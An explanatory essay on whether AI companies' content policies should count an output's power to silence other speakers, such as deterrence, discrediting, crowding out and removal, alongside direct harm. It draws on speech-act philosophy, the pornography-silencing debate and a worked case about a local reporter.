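# Should AI content policies weigh outputs that silence or drive out other speakers?

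## How can one person's speech keep another from speaking?

Silencing is any process by which some people's speech stops others from speaking, or stops their words from reaching anyone or having their intended effect. Arguments about free speech have mostly concerned governments, which can close a newspaper or jail a pamphleteer. Private people can also drive a speaker out of public discussion using only speech, such as threats, smears, a faked confession, or floods of messages. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images, or audio on request, can supply this material quickly and in quantity. Companies justify most of their rules for assistants by the harm an output does to someone. It is less clear whether they should also consider that an output may leave someone else unable to speak.

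### The rules an assistant works under

A content policy is the set of rules on what an AI assistant may produce and what people may use it for. It usually has three layers. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with the product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, describes such rules as one part of a wider system of safeguards. Model behaviour rules cover how the assistant should respond to a request, when it should decline, and what tone it should take. OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Filters are separate software that checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them. The layers sometimes give different results. For example, a request for a picture of a mayor in handcuffs may break no rule in the usage policy,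 but a filter may still block it because it combines a real face with an arrest.

Direct harm is injury that an output, or its immediate use, does to an identifiable person. It includes violence, fraud, distress and breaches of privacy. If an assistant writes a convincing fake letter from a bank and a pensioner loses her savings to it, the harm is direct because she is an identifiable victim and the letter led directly to her loss.

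Two examples from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, recalled in Langton (2026), *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, show how silencing differs from direct harm. Libel law restricts speech to spare people harm and suffering, while rules of order at a meeting forbid heckling so that others can speak. Rae Langton, a Cambridge philosopher whose work since 1993 has shaped much of the debate on silencing, describes libel as a conflict between liberty and something else, and heckling as a conflict within liberty itself. A content policy that addresses only direct harm resembles libel law. If it also weighed silencing, it would partly resemble rules of order.

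### Saying, doing and bringing about

A speaker does several things with a sentence, so there are several ways to stop her. In *How to do things with Words*, his 1955 Harvard lectures, J. L. Austin distinguished three acts. Harris and McKinney illustrate them in *Speech-Act Theory* with the remark "You can't park your car there." The locutionary act is uttering those words with their ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act, or illocution, is what the speaker does in uttering them. She may be describing a local bylaw or giving an order, and the words alone do not show which. The perlocutionary act is what she brings about by uttering them, such as annoying the driver or getting him to move.

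Austin offered a rough way to tell the last two apart. A person can warn somebody by saying "I warn you", but can't convince somebody by saying "I convince you", because convincing depends on the effect on the hearer.

Warning also depends on the hearer, though less. Suppose the speaker wants to warn the driver that a tow truck is on its way, but he has headphones on or thinks she is joking. On Austin's account, she has tried to warn him and failed, because an audience must hear the words and take them in the right sense. Austin called this uptake, the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is trying to do. Harris and McKinney describe a rival school that ties the act to the speaker's intention, so that she did warn the driver and failed only to communicate with him. Uptake doesn't require the driver to believe the warning. He may understand it, decide that she wants the space for herself,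 and stay where he is.

### Five ways to silence a speaker

Deterrence stops people from speaking at all by making them afraid or unwilling to. Lawyers often call this a chilling effect. Langton compares one kind of silence to a law that punishes speech, and she thinks social norms can carry penalties much as laws do. The people she has in mind include racial groups who face hate speech and journalists whom politicians demonise.

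Austin classes deterring as a perlocutionary act, one defined by its effect on the listener, so it can happen without any threat. He noticed that one person may deter another without guile, by telling him what would follow if he went ahead. An editor who explains to a trainee how the town's landlords treat journalists may deter the trainee from writing a story as effectively as a landlord's threat would. The effect is hard to measure because an article that nobody wrote leaves little trace.

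In illocutionary disablement, a person can say the words but cannot perform the act she intends by saying them. Langton's clearest examples come from law. A black South African who tried to vote under apartheid did not cast a vote, because the law gave him no power to cast one. This differs from an order to stay away from the polls, which he could have disobeyed.

Informal habits can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that a bet needs someone to accept it. Similarly, a notorious promise-breaker may eventually be unable to promise anything, because nobody around him will accept his promises. He brought that on himself, but a community could do the same to a blameless person if enough of its members declined to take her words as she meant them. Langton's best-known claim, which has many critics, is that pornography does this to women's refusals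 of sex. Disablement can look like deterrence from the outside because, as Langton observes, people who know that their words will count for nothing may stop bothering to say them.

When a speaker is discredited, she can still speak and perform the speech act she intends, and her hearers understand her, but they unfairly refuse to believe her. The unfairness distinguishes discrediting from ordinary failure to persuade, which happens to everyone who argues in public. *Silence is the failure to do things with words* (Evaristo, 2019) reports that after a lecture in Los Angeles, the law professor Larry Sager asked Langton whether silencing was any different from being on the losing side of an argument. She answered that failure of the speech act itself is "a more profound kind of silencing" than failure to persuade.

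Some philosophers deny that a failure to persuade infringes free speech at all. Rachman's *Does Pornography Silence Women?* borrows Alexander Bird's argument that if speakers had a right to be found convincing, nobody could ever permissibly find their case unconvincing. Spewak argues more narrowly that participants in a conversation have a legitimate claim to make certain moves in it, and that hearers silence a speaker when they block those moves without a legitimate justification. That seems right, but it means that identifying discrediting requires knowing why people disbelieve a speaker as well as how many do, since a record of past errors may justify disbelief in a way that a forged document does not.

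A heckler can silence a speaker just by being louder, without frightening her, twisting her words or damaging her name. Crowding out has the same effect when so many other messages arrive that nobody notices hers. In Austin's terms, her attempt fails earlier than one that hearers misread, because they never catch the words. John Stuart Mill, in a passage that Langton quotes, thought that truth has a chance only if its advocates put it in such a way "as to be listened to". Still, no speaker is entitled to everyone's attention, and crowding out may be nobody's fault. Unlike a heckler, who means to drown someone out, a thousand people who write to the council in the same week may each want only to have their say.

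Removal takes away a speaker's platform, such as her social media account, her column, or her place at a meeting. Someone who wants her gone accuses her to a person with the power to exclude her, such as a moderator or an employer. That person believes the accusation and suspends her. This can happen even if she is unafraid and her readers trust her and want to hear more. Removal resembles an old-fashioned ban in having a rule and a penalty, but a private complainant triggers it, possibly with a lie. Truthful complaints also get people removed, and a moderator who suspends someone for real threats has good reason to do so.

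### A reporter and seven requests

In an invented case, a reporter on a small-town newspaper is covering a dispute over a plan to build 300 flats on the site of a disused bus depot. The council has opened a public consultation, feelings are running high, and each camp thinks she favours the other. Over a few weeks, various people make requests about her to an AI assistant.

One resident asks an AI for a sharp column criticizing a newspaper reporter. The column should argue that her reporting is lazy, that she quotes the developer too often and that the paper should put someone else on the story. Another person asks for 200 messages telling her to quit, each in a different voice and style and none containing a threat. Most of the messages would seem like ordinary rudeness if read individually.

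Two requests use her likeness. One person uploads the photograph that runs beside her articles and asks for a sexualised image of her. Another supplies a recording from a local radio interview and asks for an audio clip of her voice offering a councillor favourable coverage for money.

Another request is for a batch of abuse reports to the social network where she posts her stories, with invented details of how she harassed residents. A campaigner asks for several thousand comments on the consultation, each written as if by a different townsperson. These comments don't mention the reporter, but they might bury those from residents who wrote in for themselves. She would also find it harder to tell her readers what the town thinks.

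The seventh request is her own. She wants help writing a public answer to the accusations and a summary of the hostile messages to show her editor. To get that help, she has to paste in a lot of abuse, and a filter that reacts to abusive language may not distinguish someone who received it from someone who wants to send it.

These requests don't always involve both direct harm and silencing. The sexualised image injures her whether or not she stops writing, so a rule against direct harm already covers it, and silencing would at most be an additional reason against it. It is hard to name anyone the flood of comments hurts directly, and any complaint would probably concern the residents whose letters go unread. The 200 messages may cause real distress and may also persuade her to drop the story. The column could make readers trust her less, but it could also be correct.

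A single request can silence someone in more than one way. If the audio clip circulates, some readers will recognize her denial but disbelieve it, which is discrediting. Others may take the denial for another fake or a joke, so that it does not register as a denial, which on Austin's view is disablement. Her editor may take her off the story, and she may decide that covering the next planning dispute is not worth it.

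### Whether it silences, and whether that should count

Whether an output silences anyone depends partly on facts, such as whether the reporter stopped writing, the residents' comments went unread, or the network suspended her account. It also depends on a philosophical question, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree over whether a speaker whom nobody understood has lost her speech act or only its effect. Answering both questions would not settle a company's content policy, which also depends on whether the silencing should count as a reason against producing the output.

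A chairman who enforces rules of order silences hecklers, and few people object. John Rawls defended such rules on the ground that they secure a greater liberty overall. Hart replied that they secure the liberty to do something more valuable than heckling, but not a greater liberty. Someone therefore has to judge that reasoned debate is worth more. Langton, who revives Hart's criticism, accepts this and leaves open which kinds of speech deserve the protection.

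A company writing rules for an assistant would have to make similar judgements. It would have to weigh what the reporter stands to lose against what the resident loses if the assistant refuses to help with his critical column, usually without knowing what either of them will do next. Counting silencing as a reason against an output doesn't by itself forbid the output, since other reasons can outweigh it. A company might give silencing great weight when someone requests 200 hostile messages and none when someone requests a column.

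## Do current AI content policies look only at direct harm?

Current AI content policies focus mainly on direct harm, but not exclusively. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, both ban some uses that could silence people without directly injuring anyone, such as faking public comments or frightening people away from politics. Neither company gives protecting other speakers as a general reason for its rules. They cite safety, privacy, honesty and people's ability to run their own lives, so the rules protect a speaker only when one of those is also at stake.

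A ban on harassment protects the small-town reporter's work even if the company wrote it to spare her distress. The company's reason matters when the wording of the ban doesn't settle a case. Suppose the 200 messages telling her to quit were all polite, each suggesting that she might be happier in another job. An assistant might agree to write them if the ban is meant to prevent distress, but if it is meant to stop people from being pushed out of public discussion, the polite messages are nearly as bad as the rude ones.

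### OpenAI's rules for customers

OpenAI groups most of its prohibitions under headings and gives a short reason for each. The reason for "Protect people" is everyone's right to safety and security, and its list includes "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" alongside weapons, self-harm and non-consensual intimate content. This is close to a pure direct-harm rule. Under privacy, customers may not use a person's image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The faked recording of the reporter offering favourable coverage for money breaks that rule, but an obvious cartoon of her probably doesn't.

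OpenAI gives a different reason for the rules under the heading "Empower people", which is that decisions about people's own lives and communities should be theirs to make. It bans deceit, spam, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities", which in politics usually means discouraging people from voting or taking part. It also bans uses that interfere with people's exercise of human rights.

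That last clause could be read broadly. Free expression is a human right, so a campaign to drive a reporter off her beat might count as interference with it. But OpenAI doesn't mention free expression there or give an example, and human rights law mainly binds governments. A reviewer at the company could just as reasonably decide that the clause doesn't cover a group of angry residents.

The campaigning rule is much more specific. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies to every user, including those with no connection to a campaign. A candidate may ask ChatGPT to help draft a speech she will give herself, but not to write a different email for each group of voters, even if someone on her staff reads every email before it goes out.

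OpenAI forbids some messages that are honest, signed and individually harmless. It says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". This is the closest either company comes to treating volume as a problem in itself, but OpenAI doesn't mention the people whose own messages might go unread.

The bus depot dispute shows how narrow the definition is, because a planning consultation involves no candidate, party or ballot measure. The campaigner who wants several thousand comments in the names of invented townspeople would still violate the ban on deceit, and OpenAI's help page lists fake comments among its examples of prohibited campaign work. If he put his own name on all of them, he would no longer be deceiving anyone. An objection would then have to rest on the bans on lobbying and spam, and OpenAI defines neither term in its usage policy.

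### The Model Spec and the person outside the conversation

Usage policies bind customers, whereas the Model Spec guides the assistant's own responses. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October of that year, instructions have five levels of authority:

- Root rules come only from the Spec and the detailed policies it contains, and nobody can override them.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or for younger users.
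- Developer instructions come from the businesses that build products on the model.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are defaults that give way even to an implied wish. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has, by implication, lifted the guideline against swearing.

This order of authority does not include the person whom an output concerns. When a resident asks for the 200 messages, the reporter is neither the user nor the developer, so she depends on a rule that outranks his request. OpenAI tried to limit the number of root rules, which rank highest. It described them as mostly prohibitions, meant to avoid catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. Lawful abuse that leads a reporter to give up her beat fits none of these categories.

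OpenAI also wanted to protect itself, and one of the Spec's three goals was to shield its own "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. An assistant might therefore refuse to fake a councillor's voice partly because the clip would embarrass OpenAI. That reason would be weaker if the voice belonged to a reporter unknown outside their town.

The same document opens with what OpenAI calls red-line principles, which go well beyond direct harm. One rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Driving one reporter out of a planning debate looks like targeted exclusion. Burying residents' comments under a flood of messages could erode participation even if every message were true. OpenAI bases the principle on the idea that humanity should control how people use AI and how AI behaves. This concern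 with self-government is closer to a concern with silencing than anything in the usage policy.

The principle's practical effect is less clear. OpenAI put the red lines in an overview written mainly for human readers, and its direct instructions to the model in the rest of the document. The overview gives the model context, but words as broad as "exclusion" don't settle whether the model should write a column calling for a reporter's replacement.

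OpenAI has since updated the Spec, publishing a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values. The model should be honest and transparent, show care, support human agency, keep harm to a minimum and be faithful to what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with an earlier one and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority basically the same. He also found that OpenAI had changed its account of what root rules are for, putting less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. This change would help a reporter whose home address someone wanted to publish, but it does little for one who faces a flood of insults.

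Two of the new values in OpenAI's Model Spec could cover silencing if OpenAI interpreted them broadly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Some requests would foreseeably lead a reporter to withdraw from public life, which would leave her less able to act.

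A passage that Mowshowitz quotes points the other way. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this possibility and help him think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about his eventual decision as a decision he has made. OpenAI bases the pause on the sender's possible regret and leaves out the effect on the recipient. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach the model little about difficult cases. Silencing produces many difficult cases, because a fair complaint about a journalist and an attempt to get rid of her may use the same words.

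### Anthropic's mixture of harm and deception

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, is meant to prevent Anthropic's products from creating or contributing to "real-world harm". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) similarly paired a commitment to intellectual freedom with guardrails against "real harm". Both phrases are broader than direct harm because they don't require an identifiable victim. Several of Anthropic's prohibitions would make little sense if they did.

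The harassment rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* do concern victims. They appear in a section on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, and they forbid users from shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing a person. A separate clause forbids coordinating harassment. That clause helps the reporter because it applies to the campaign as a whole. A request for all 200 messages at once is a request to coordinate, however mild each message is.

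In its section on democratic processes, Anthropic bans content designed to "suppress voter turnout or discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation". This is an almost explicit ban on deterrence, and it is meant to protect the democratic process, whether or not anyone suffers distress. But it covers only deterrence by deception or intimidation, so a calm and accurate letter telling residents what it costs to fight a developer in court would be allowed, even if it deterred them all. Anthropic also leaves open whether reporting on a council counts as political participation.

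Another section deals with deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The company had already banned this, but the rules were scattered across several sections. The new section covers both political and commercial deception, and its bans include fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held".

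The campaigner's invented townspeople do this by making one man's opinion look like the town's. But Anthropic describes the wrong as one done to the audience, which ends up with a false belief about public opinion. The rule doesn't mention the residents whose real letters go unread, though they benefit from it.

Anthropic has also become more permissive towards campaigns that don't deceive anyone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that the new policy dropped a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting. OpenAI forbids even honest campaigns to tailor messages to individual voters, while Anthropic mainly asks whether a campaign is hiding or faking something.

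One clause does seem meant to protect speech. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to find specific content for a government to censor. The rule wouldn't cover a property company looking for critical posts to report, or a newspaper owner looking for disloyal columns. Anthropic can also tailor its restrictions to the work of certain government customers by contract, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The passage on those contracts doesn't list the censorship rule, or any other, as exempt from such changes.

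### Coverage of the five ways of silencing

The table sets the clauses against the five ways of silencing a speaker, with each company's ground in brackets.

| Way of silencing | OpenAI | Anthropic | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Threats, intimidation and harassment (safety); demobilization (people's power to decide) | Harassment, alone or coordinated (psychological harm); discouraging political participation by deception or intimidation (democracy) | Discouragement that is polite, lawful and true |
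| Illocutionary disablement | No clause aimed at it; the likeness rule removes one cause (privacy) | No clause aimed at it; the impersonation ban removes one cause (disinformation) | Habits of not taking a person's words as she means them |
| Discrediting | Defamation (safety); confusing use of a likeness (privacy) | Misleading information about a person; impersonation (disinformation) | Selective but accurate attacks |
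| Crowding out | Spam; campaign messages at scale (people's power to decide; time to adapt) | Spam (abusive practices); fake personas (deception); automated messages to officials that hide their artificial origin (democracy) | Signed and openly automated messages outside election campaigns |
| Removal | Defamation (safety); human review of high-stakes employment actions (people's power to decide) | Misleading information about a person (disinformation); finding content for governments to censor (surveillance and censorship); human review of employment decisions (harm to individuals) | Accurate complaints made in order to get someone excluded |

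The policies best cover silencing that involves a threat or a lie. Both companies would have good grounds to refuse the faked audio clip and the invented abuse reports, because each contains a falsehood about an identifiable woman. Disablement gets the least attention. That may be reasonable, since a single output rarely causes it and most customers would not understand a rule against making people unable to perform speech acts.

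If the reporter's editor asked an AI system whether to suspend her, Anthropic would require a qualified person to review the recommendation and would require the editor to tell her that AI was involved. OpenAI likewise forbids automating high-stakes employment actions without human review. These rules guard against AI deciding alone, but they don't help much if the human reviewer believes a false complaint. Neither company lists suspending a social media account among its high-stakes decisions.

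### Volume without disguise, and pressure within the law

Suppose a landlord sends the council 3,000 different letters in favour of the flats. He signs every one, labels them as AI-written and gets his facts right. Three council officers have a fortnight to read the responses, so most residents' letters go unread. Under Anthropic's policy, he hasn't created a fake persona or hidden that the letters are AI-written. The policy bans spam but doesn't define it, and letters to a public body that has asked for them aren't an obvious example. OpenAI has a firmer basis for refusing to write the letters because its policy bans lobbying.

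OpenAI's work against influence operations follows the same pattern. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they want. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel, whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work. The campaign seems to have reached rather few people, but it still meets the definition. The definition doesn't cover the landlord's letters, even though they might decide the consultation.

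OpenAI once barred customers from building tweet generators, a rule it clarified in its February 2021 changelog. Banning a type of product avoids arguments about each user's motives, but it would also stop a charity that wanted help with a week of posts.

Lawful pressure on a critic is the other large gap. The developer's press officer might ask an assistant for a letter to the reporter's editor that lists a dozen small but real errors in her stories and suggests that someone else cover the site. He might then ask for another letter each week until the editor takes the reporter off the story. He would have told no lies and made no threats, and if the letters were courteous, it would be a stretch to call them harassment.

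It isn't clear that a company should close this gap. People are entitled to complain about bad journalism more than once, and an assistant that receives only one of the letters has too little information to distinguish a writer who wants accuracy from one who wants the journalist gone. The gap in volume is easier to criticise, because the landlord could make his case in a single letter and lose only the advantage of sending many.

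Some of the existing wording could itself silence speakers. Anthropic's ban on shaming or humiliating individuals is meant to prevent distress, but read strictly, it could block the resident's column about the reporter's lazy work, since published criticism often embarrasses its target. The reporter could also be refused help in answering the accusations if a filter reacts to the abuse she has pasted in. Both usage policies consist mostly of prohibitions and requirements, and neither entitles her to assistance. OpenAI does let users appeal against enforcement mistakes, and Anthropic tells them that a blocked output doesn't in itself mean they have broken a rule.

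### From written rule to actual behaviour

A prohibition protects the reporter only if it changes what the assistant does. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes two ways developers build their policies into models. They filter the training data, as OpenAI did when it reduced inappropriate erotic content in GPT-4's training data. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Meta listed defamation among the risks it wanted this training to reduce in Llama 2.

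Both methods seem better suited to outputs that look wrong on their own, such as a defamatory paragraph, which a rater can recognise. The two-thousandth comment on a bus depot looks just like the first, and a model trained to refuse it would also learn to refuse ordinary letters to the council. A company has to watch what an account does over time to catch crowding out.

The companies' own statements show that their models and customers don't always follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Model Spec that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" the document. Anthropic had already prohibited fake news networks when it found customers using Claude to run them. Its policy allows it to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off such customers, but doing so doesn't withdraw any messages already in circulation.

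## Can speech take away another person's power to do things with words?

Content policies pay less attention to illocutionary disablement than to any other way of silencing a speaker, but philosophers have written about it the most. Their debate began with pornography, and most of their examples concern women who refuse sex. The more general claim is that what some people say can affect how hearers take other people's words, and so what those other people can do by speaking. A modest form of that claim has survived thirty years of criticism. It is much harder to show that any particular material has this effect, or how often.

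### From a slogan to an argument

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon wrote in 1987 that "the free speech of men silences the free speech of women". She meant pornography, and she campaigned with the writer Andrea Dworkin for local laws that would have let people sue over it for damages and to stop further publication. Many philosophers found the slogan baffling, and Maitra (2009), in *Silencing Speech*, explained why. The slogan seems false if it means that pornography stops women from uttering words, and if it means something else, it is unclear how anyone has been silenced.

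Langton offered an answer in her 1993 paper *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts*. Drawing on Austin, she argued that a woman might remain free to say "no" and yet lose the ability to refuse by saying it. Hornsby and Langton (1998), in *Free Speech and Illocution*, then connected this loss to the right to free speech. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to perform illocutions, such as refusing, warning and protesting, as well as the freedom to utter words.
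2. A speaker fully succeeds in refusing only if her hearer recognises that she is trying to refuse.
3. Some pornography shows women who say "no" without meaning it, and some men who watch it come to hear real women's refusals in the same way.
4. These men sometimes fail to recognise a refusal, so the woman says "no" but does not fully succeed in refusing.
5. Some pornography therefore silences some women and limits their freedom of speech.

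Hornsby and Langton defend the opening premise by arguing that "speech", in arguments about free speech, should mean whatever a correct justification of the right would protect. If the right matters because people need to inform, criticise and argue with one another, a right merely to produce sounds and marks would be worth little.

Caroline West's thought experiment, which Lorna Finlayson retells in *How to Screw Things with Words*, supports the same point. A government gives every citizen a brain chip that switches off their ability to understand English whenever a member of one group speaks. Members of that group can say whatever they like without punishment, but it would still be strange to say that they have free speech.

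The argument does not establish that a government should restrict pornography, and Ronald Dworkin and other liberals reject that further step, mostly for political reasons. The argument is also weaker than MacKinnon's original claim that pornography is itself an act of silencing, since it requires only that pornography cause some hearers to misunderstand. Most later writers have discussed this causal claim.

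### The actor who shouts "fire"

Langton took one of her best-known examples from the philosopher Donald Davidson. An actor is playing a scene that calls for a fire. He screams "Fire!", insists that he means it and tells people to look at the smoke. Then a real fire breaks out in the theatre. He shouts the same things to warn the audience, but they think he is still acting and stay in their seats. Anything he adds to show that he is serious sounds like more of the play. On Langton's account, he tries to warn them but fails.

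Langton thinks a woman who says "no" to sex is sometimes in the actor's position. A man may have learnt to hear "no" as something women say when they are willing. He doesn't recognise a refusal, so on Langton's account the woman hasn't managed to make one. If a man recognises that she is refusing and rapes her anyway, she has performed her speech act and he has ignored it.

Protest can fail similarly. Linda Marchiano, who had appeared in pornography as Linda Lovelace, wrote *Ordeal* to denounce the industry and describe how she had taken part unwillingly. Booksellers listed it in catalogues of erotic material, and some buyers took it for more pornography.

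Langton compared these cases to a black South African's attempt to vote under apartheid. Wyatt, in *Failing to Do Things with Words*, argues that this was a mistake. Everyone who watched the man mark his ballot paper could see that he was trying to vote, but the law gave him no procedure for doing it. The actor does have a procedure for warning people, which is to shout, but in a theatre the convention of playing a part is more prominent. He might still warn the audience by jumping off the stage, or by shouting until one of them repeats the warning.

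Wyatt compares the actor to someone drowned out by loud music, except that the audience hears his words but misses his purpose. She adds that the theatrical convention depends on the ordinary one, since a character in a play can give a warning by shouting "Fire!" only because people outside the theatre do. Similarly, a man who hears "no" as part of a sexual script in which good girls pretend to be unwilling relies on the fact that people use "no" to refuse.

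Wyatt's distinction seems right, and it helps with cases far from pornography. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for fifty posts in the small-town reporter's style, each a comic denial that she takes bribes from developers. The parody works because readers know what a denial looks like, but after a week of these posts, they may mistake her real denial for another parody. She can still deny the charge in her own newspaper or at a council meeting, whereas the black voter had no such alternative until the law changed.

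### Can a refusal succeed if nobody recognises it?

Several critics reject the premise that refusing requires uptake. Daniel Jacobson argued in 1995 that a speaker needs, at most, to aim for uptake. If a competent listener would take her words as an unambiguous warning, she has given a warning, whoever is actually listening. On this view, the woman in Langton's example does refuse. She suffers "perlocutionary frustration", since her refusal doesn't have the effect she wants.

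Alexander Bird also denied in 2002 that refusal needs uptake. In one of his cases, a burglar reads a warning sign and wrongly assumes that it is insincere, but the sign has surely still warned him. Mary Kate McGowan and three co-authors replied in 2011 that the burglar recognised the warning and was mistaken only about its sincerity. His case therefore shows little about a hearer who doesn't recognise any warning.

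McGowan's own counterexample, in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal* (2009), is better. A police officer signals to a motorist to pull over. Arguably, the officer's authority obliges the motorist to stop even if he doesn't understand what the officer means.

McGowan thinks that refusing sex also involves authority. Suppose Sally tells Carl, truthfully, that Cindy doesn't want to sleep with him. Carl has the information, but Cindy hasn't refused him, because Sally has no authority over Cindy's body. When Cindy herself says "no", she denies him permission. If refusing means denying permission, her refusal may succeed even when Carl misunderstands it, as the officer's signal does.

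McGowan still defends Hornsby and Langton. She says they are really interested in whether a woman can communicate her refusal, and nobody can communicate something to a hearer who doesn't grasp it. Hornsby and Langton had replied to Jacobson in a similar way. They accept that people may use the word "warn" even when the hearer missed the warning, but they reserve "the illocutionary act of warning" for what the philosopher John Searle called fully succeeding. They also question Jacobson's appeal to a competent listener, because if "competent" just means able to recognise what the speaker intends, his test depends only on what she intended.

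This reply saves the argument but makes it less dramatic. Both sides can now agree that the woman refused, in the sense that she withdrew permission, and that the man didn't understand her. They disagree only over whether freedom of speech includes some protection against being misunderstood, which the grammar of "refuse" can't settle.

### Would silencing excuse the man?

Jacobson's more disturbing objection is that if a woman whose "no" misfires has not refused, she might seem to have consented, and the man might seem not to have raped her. An argument meant to help women would then give rapists a defence.

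Langton answers that failing to refuse is different from consenting, since a woman who is asleep does neither. Hornsby and Langton add that nobody can consent without intending to, so a man's mistake cannot mean that she consented. They recognise that many legal definitions of rape also consider what the man believed, for example by asking whether he was reckless about her consent. A court would have to ask that question whatever philosophers decided about her speech act.

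Finlayson accepts the distinction but thinks Jacobson could restate his objection. If a hearer's understanding determines what a woman does with her words, a man who hears "no" as "yes" might turn her refusal into consent. Whether that follows depends on how much power the hearer has over which act she performs. *Your word against mine* (McDonald 2020) describes a "ratification" theory, on which the speaker's intention fixes which act she might perform and the hearer can only make it succeed or fail. On that theory, a misunderstanding can at worst make her refusal fail, and can't turn it into consent.

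The danger comes from rival "constitution" theories, according to which the hearer's uptake largely determines which act the speaker performs. *Whose Uptake Matters?* (Harrison and Tanter, 2024) examines the troubling consequence these theories appear to have for sexual refusal. Anyone who wants to use the silencing argument therefore has good reason to prefer ratification.

*Linguistic Authority and Convention in a Speech Act Analysis of Pornography* (Wieland 2007) presents a version of the problem that is harder to avoid. Words get their meanings from convention, and each use strengthens the convention. Suppose pornography uses "no" to mean "yes" so often that this becomes what the word means in sexual situations. A man who takes it that way would then arguably have understood it correctly, and he would lack the guilty mind that the crime requires. Wieland finds this intolerable and concludes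 that philosophers should reject the Langton-Hornsby view. She thinks they can avoid the result only by retreating from the claim that pornography silences women.

Her dilemma seems to depend on the meaning of "no" having really changed. The silencing argument requires only that some men wrongly believe it has. Such a man misunderstands the word, and he may be to blame for that. English law has reflected this since the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which requires a belief in consent to be reasonable. Before that, a sincere belief was enough for an acquittal.

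### Authority and evidence

MacKinnon's stronger claim, that pornography is itself an act of silencing, faces a different difficulty because acts that change what other people may do usually require authority. A judge convicts a defendant by pronouncing him guilty in court, but the same words have no legal effect if she says them to someone outside it. It isn't obvious that anyone has given pornographers comparable authority over what women's words count as.

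Wieland thinks speakers need very little authority to silence others. A "Whites only" sign discriminates whether a government official, a restaurant owner or a householder puts it up, because even the owner and the householder have some authority in a small domain. People need no special status to influence what a word means, as long as they use it in a certain way often enough.

Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, describes another source of authority, called accommodation. If hearers go along with a speaker as if she had the authority her words require, she can acquire it under the right conditions. Langton's examples include a desert-island leader and a quack doctor. Both accounts help explain how pornographers might have authority, but neither shows that their audiences actually give it to them.

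The causal version requires evidence, even though it does not require the speaker to have authority. Leslie Green called Langton's scenario "almost certainly the least likely form of date rape", and Jacobson also thought it unlikely. Finlayson agrees that rape does not usually result from an honest misunderstanding. The closest documented case she discusses is *DPP v Morgan* (1975), an English case in which a husband invited friends to have sex with his wife and told them her resistance would be a pretence. The jury concluded that the men had known her resistance was genuine.

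Finlayson defends Langton's scenario as a teaching model that illustrates how the way people see women can weaken women's protests. It doesn't have to resemble a typical rape, just as a plastic skeleton doesn't have to be made of bone. This is a fair defence of the philosophy, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to restrict something, because a restriction needs evidence that the harm happens. Langton has said that she doesn't know how common her scenario is.

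In a 2026 paper, Langton offers some evidence from a 2013 study of how young people in England understand consent. Researchers gave teenagers invented stories, including one in which boys raped a girl who had said no. Some teenagers took her clothes as a yes, and one compared her top to a big flashing sign. These answers suggest that some young people give a girl's words less weight than what they read into her appearance. But another answer was that the assault was her fault for wearing the top, which sounds as if whoever gave it understood her refusal and blamed her anyway. Answers to a story also can't establish that pornography caused these attitudes.

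### Accounts that rely less on Austin

If communication is what matters, the argument may not need Austin's theory of illocution. Maitra builds her version on Paul Grice's account of communication in terms of intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by trying to produce a response in her hearer, partly by getting him to recognise that she is trying. If others prevent him from recognising this, she loses what she needs from speech, whether or not philosophers say she performed the act.

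Maitra begins by arguing that speech gets special protection because of its benefits, and that silencing deprives people of those benefits. McGowan thinks Maitra's version serves Hornsby and Langton's purposes better than their own does.

People misunderstand each other every day, so an account of this kind also needs a way to exclude ordinary failures of communication, such as those caused by a bad telephone line. One possibility, which McGowan mentions and Maitra has discussed, is to require that the failure be systematic. A reader who misreads one post by the reporter doesn't silence her, but fifty parodies that lead readers to misread her denials all week might.

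McGowan identifies another way a speaker can fail, even when the hearer understands. A slave owner may realise that an enslaved woman is trying to refuse him but believe she has no right to because she is his property. A husband may likewise believe that his wife has no right to refuse him, or an employer that a worker has no right to decline overtime. McGowan points out that such people also won't ask for consent, since they see no need for it.

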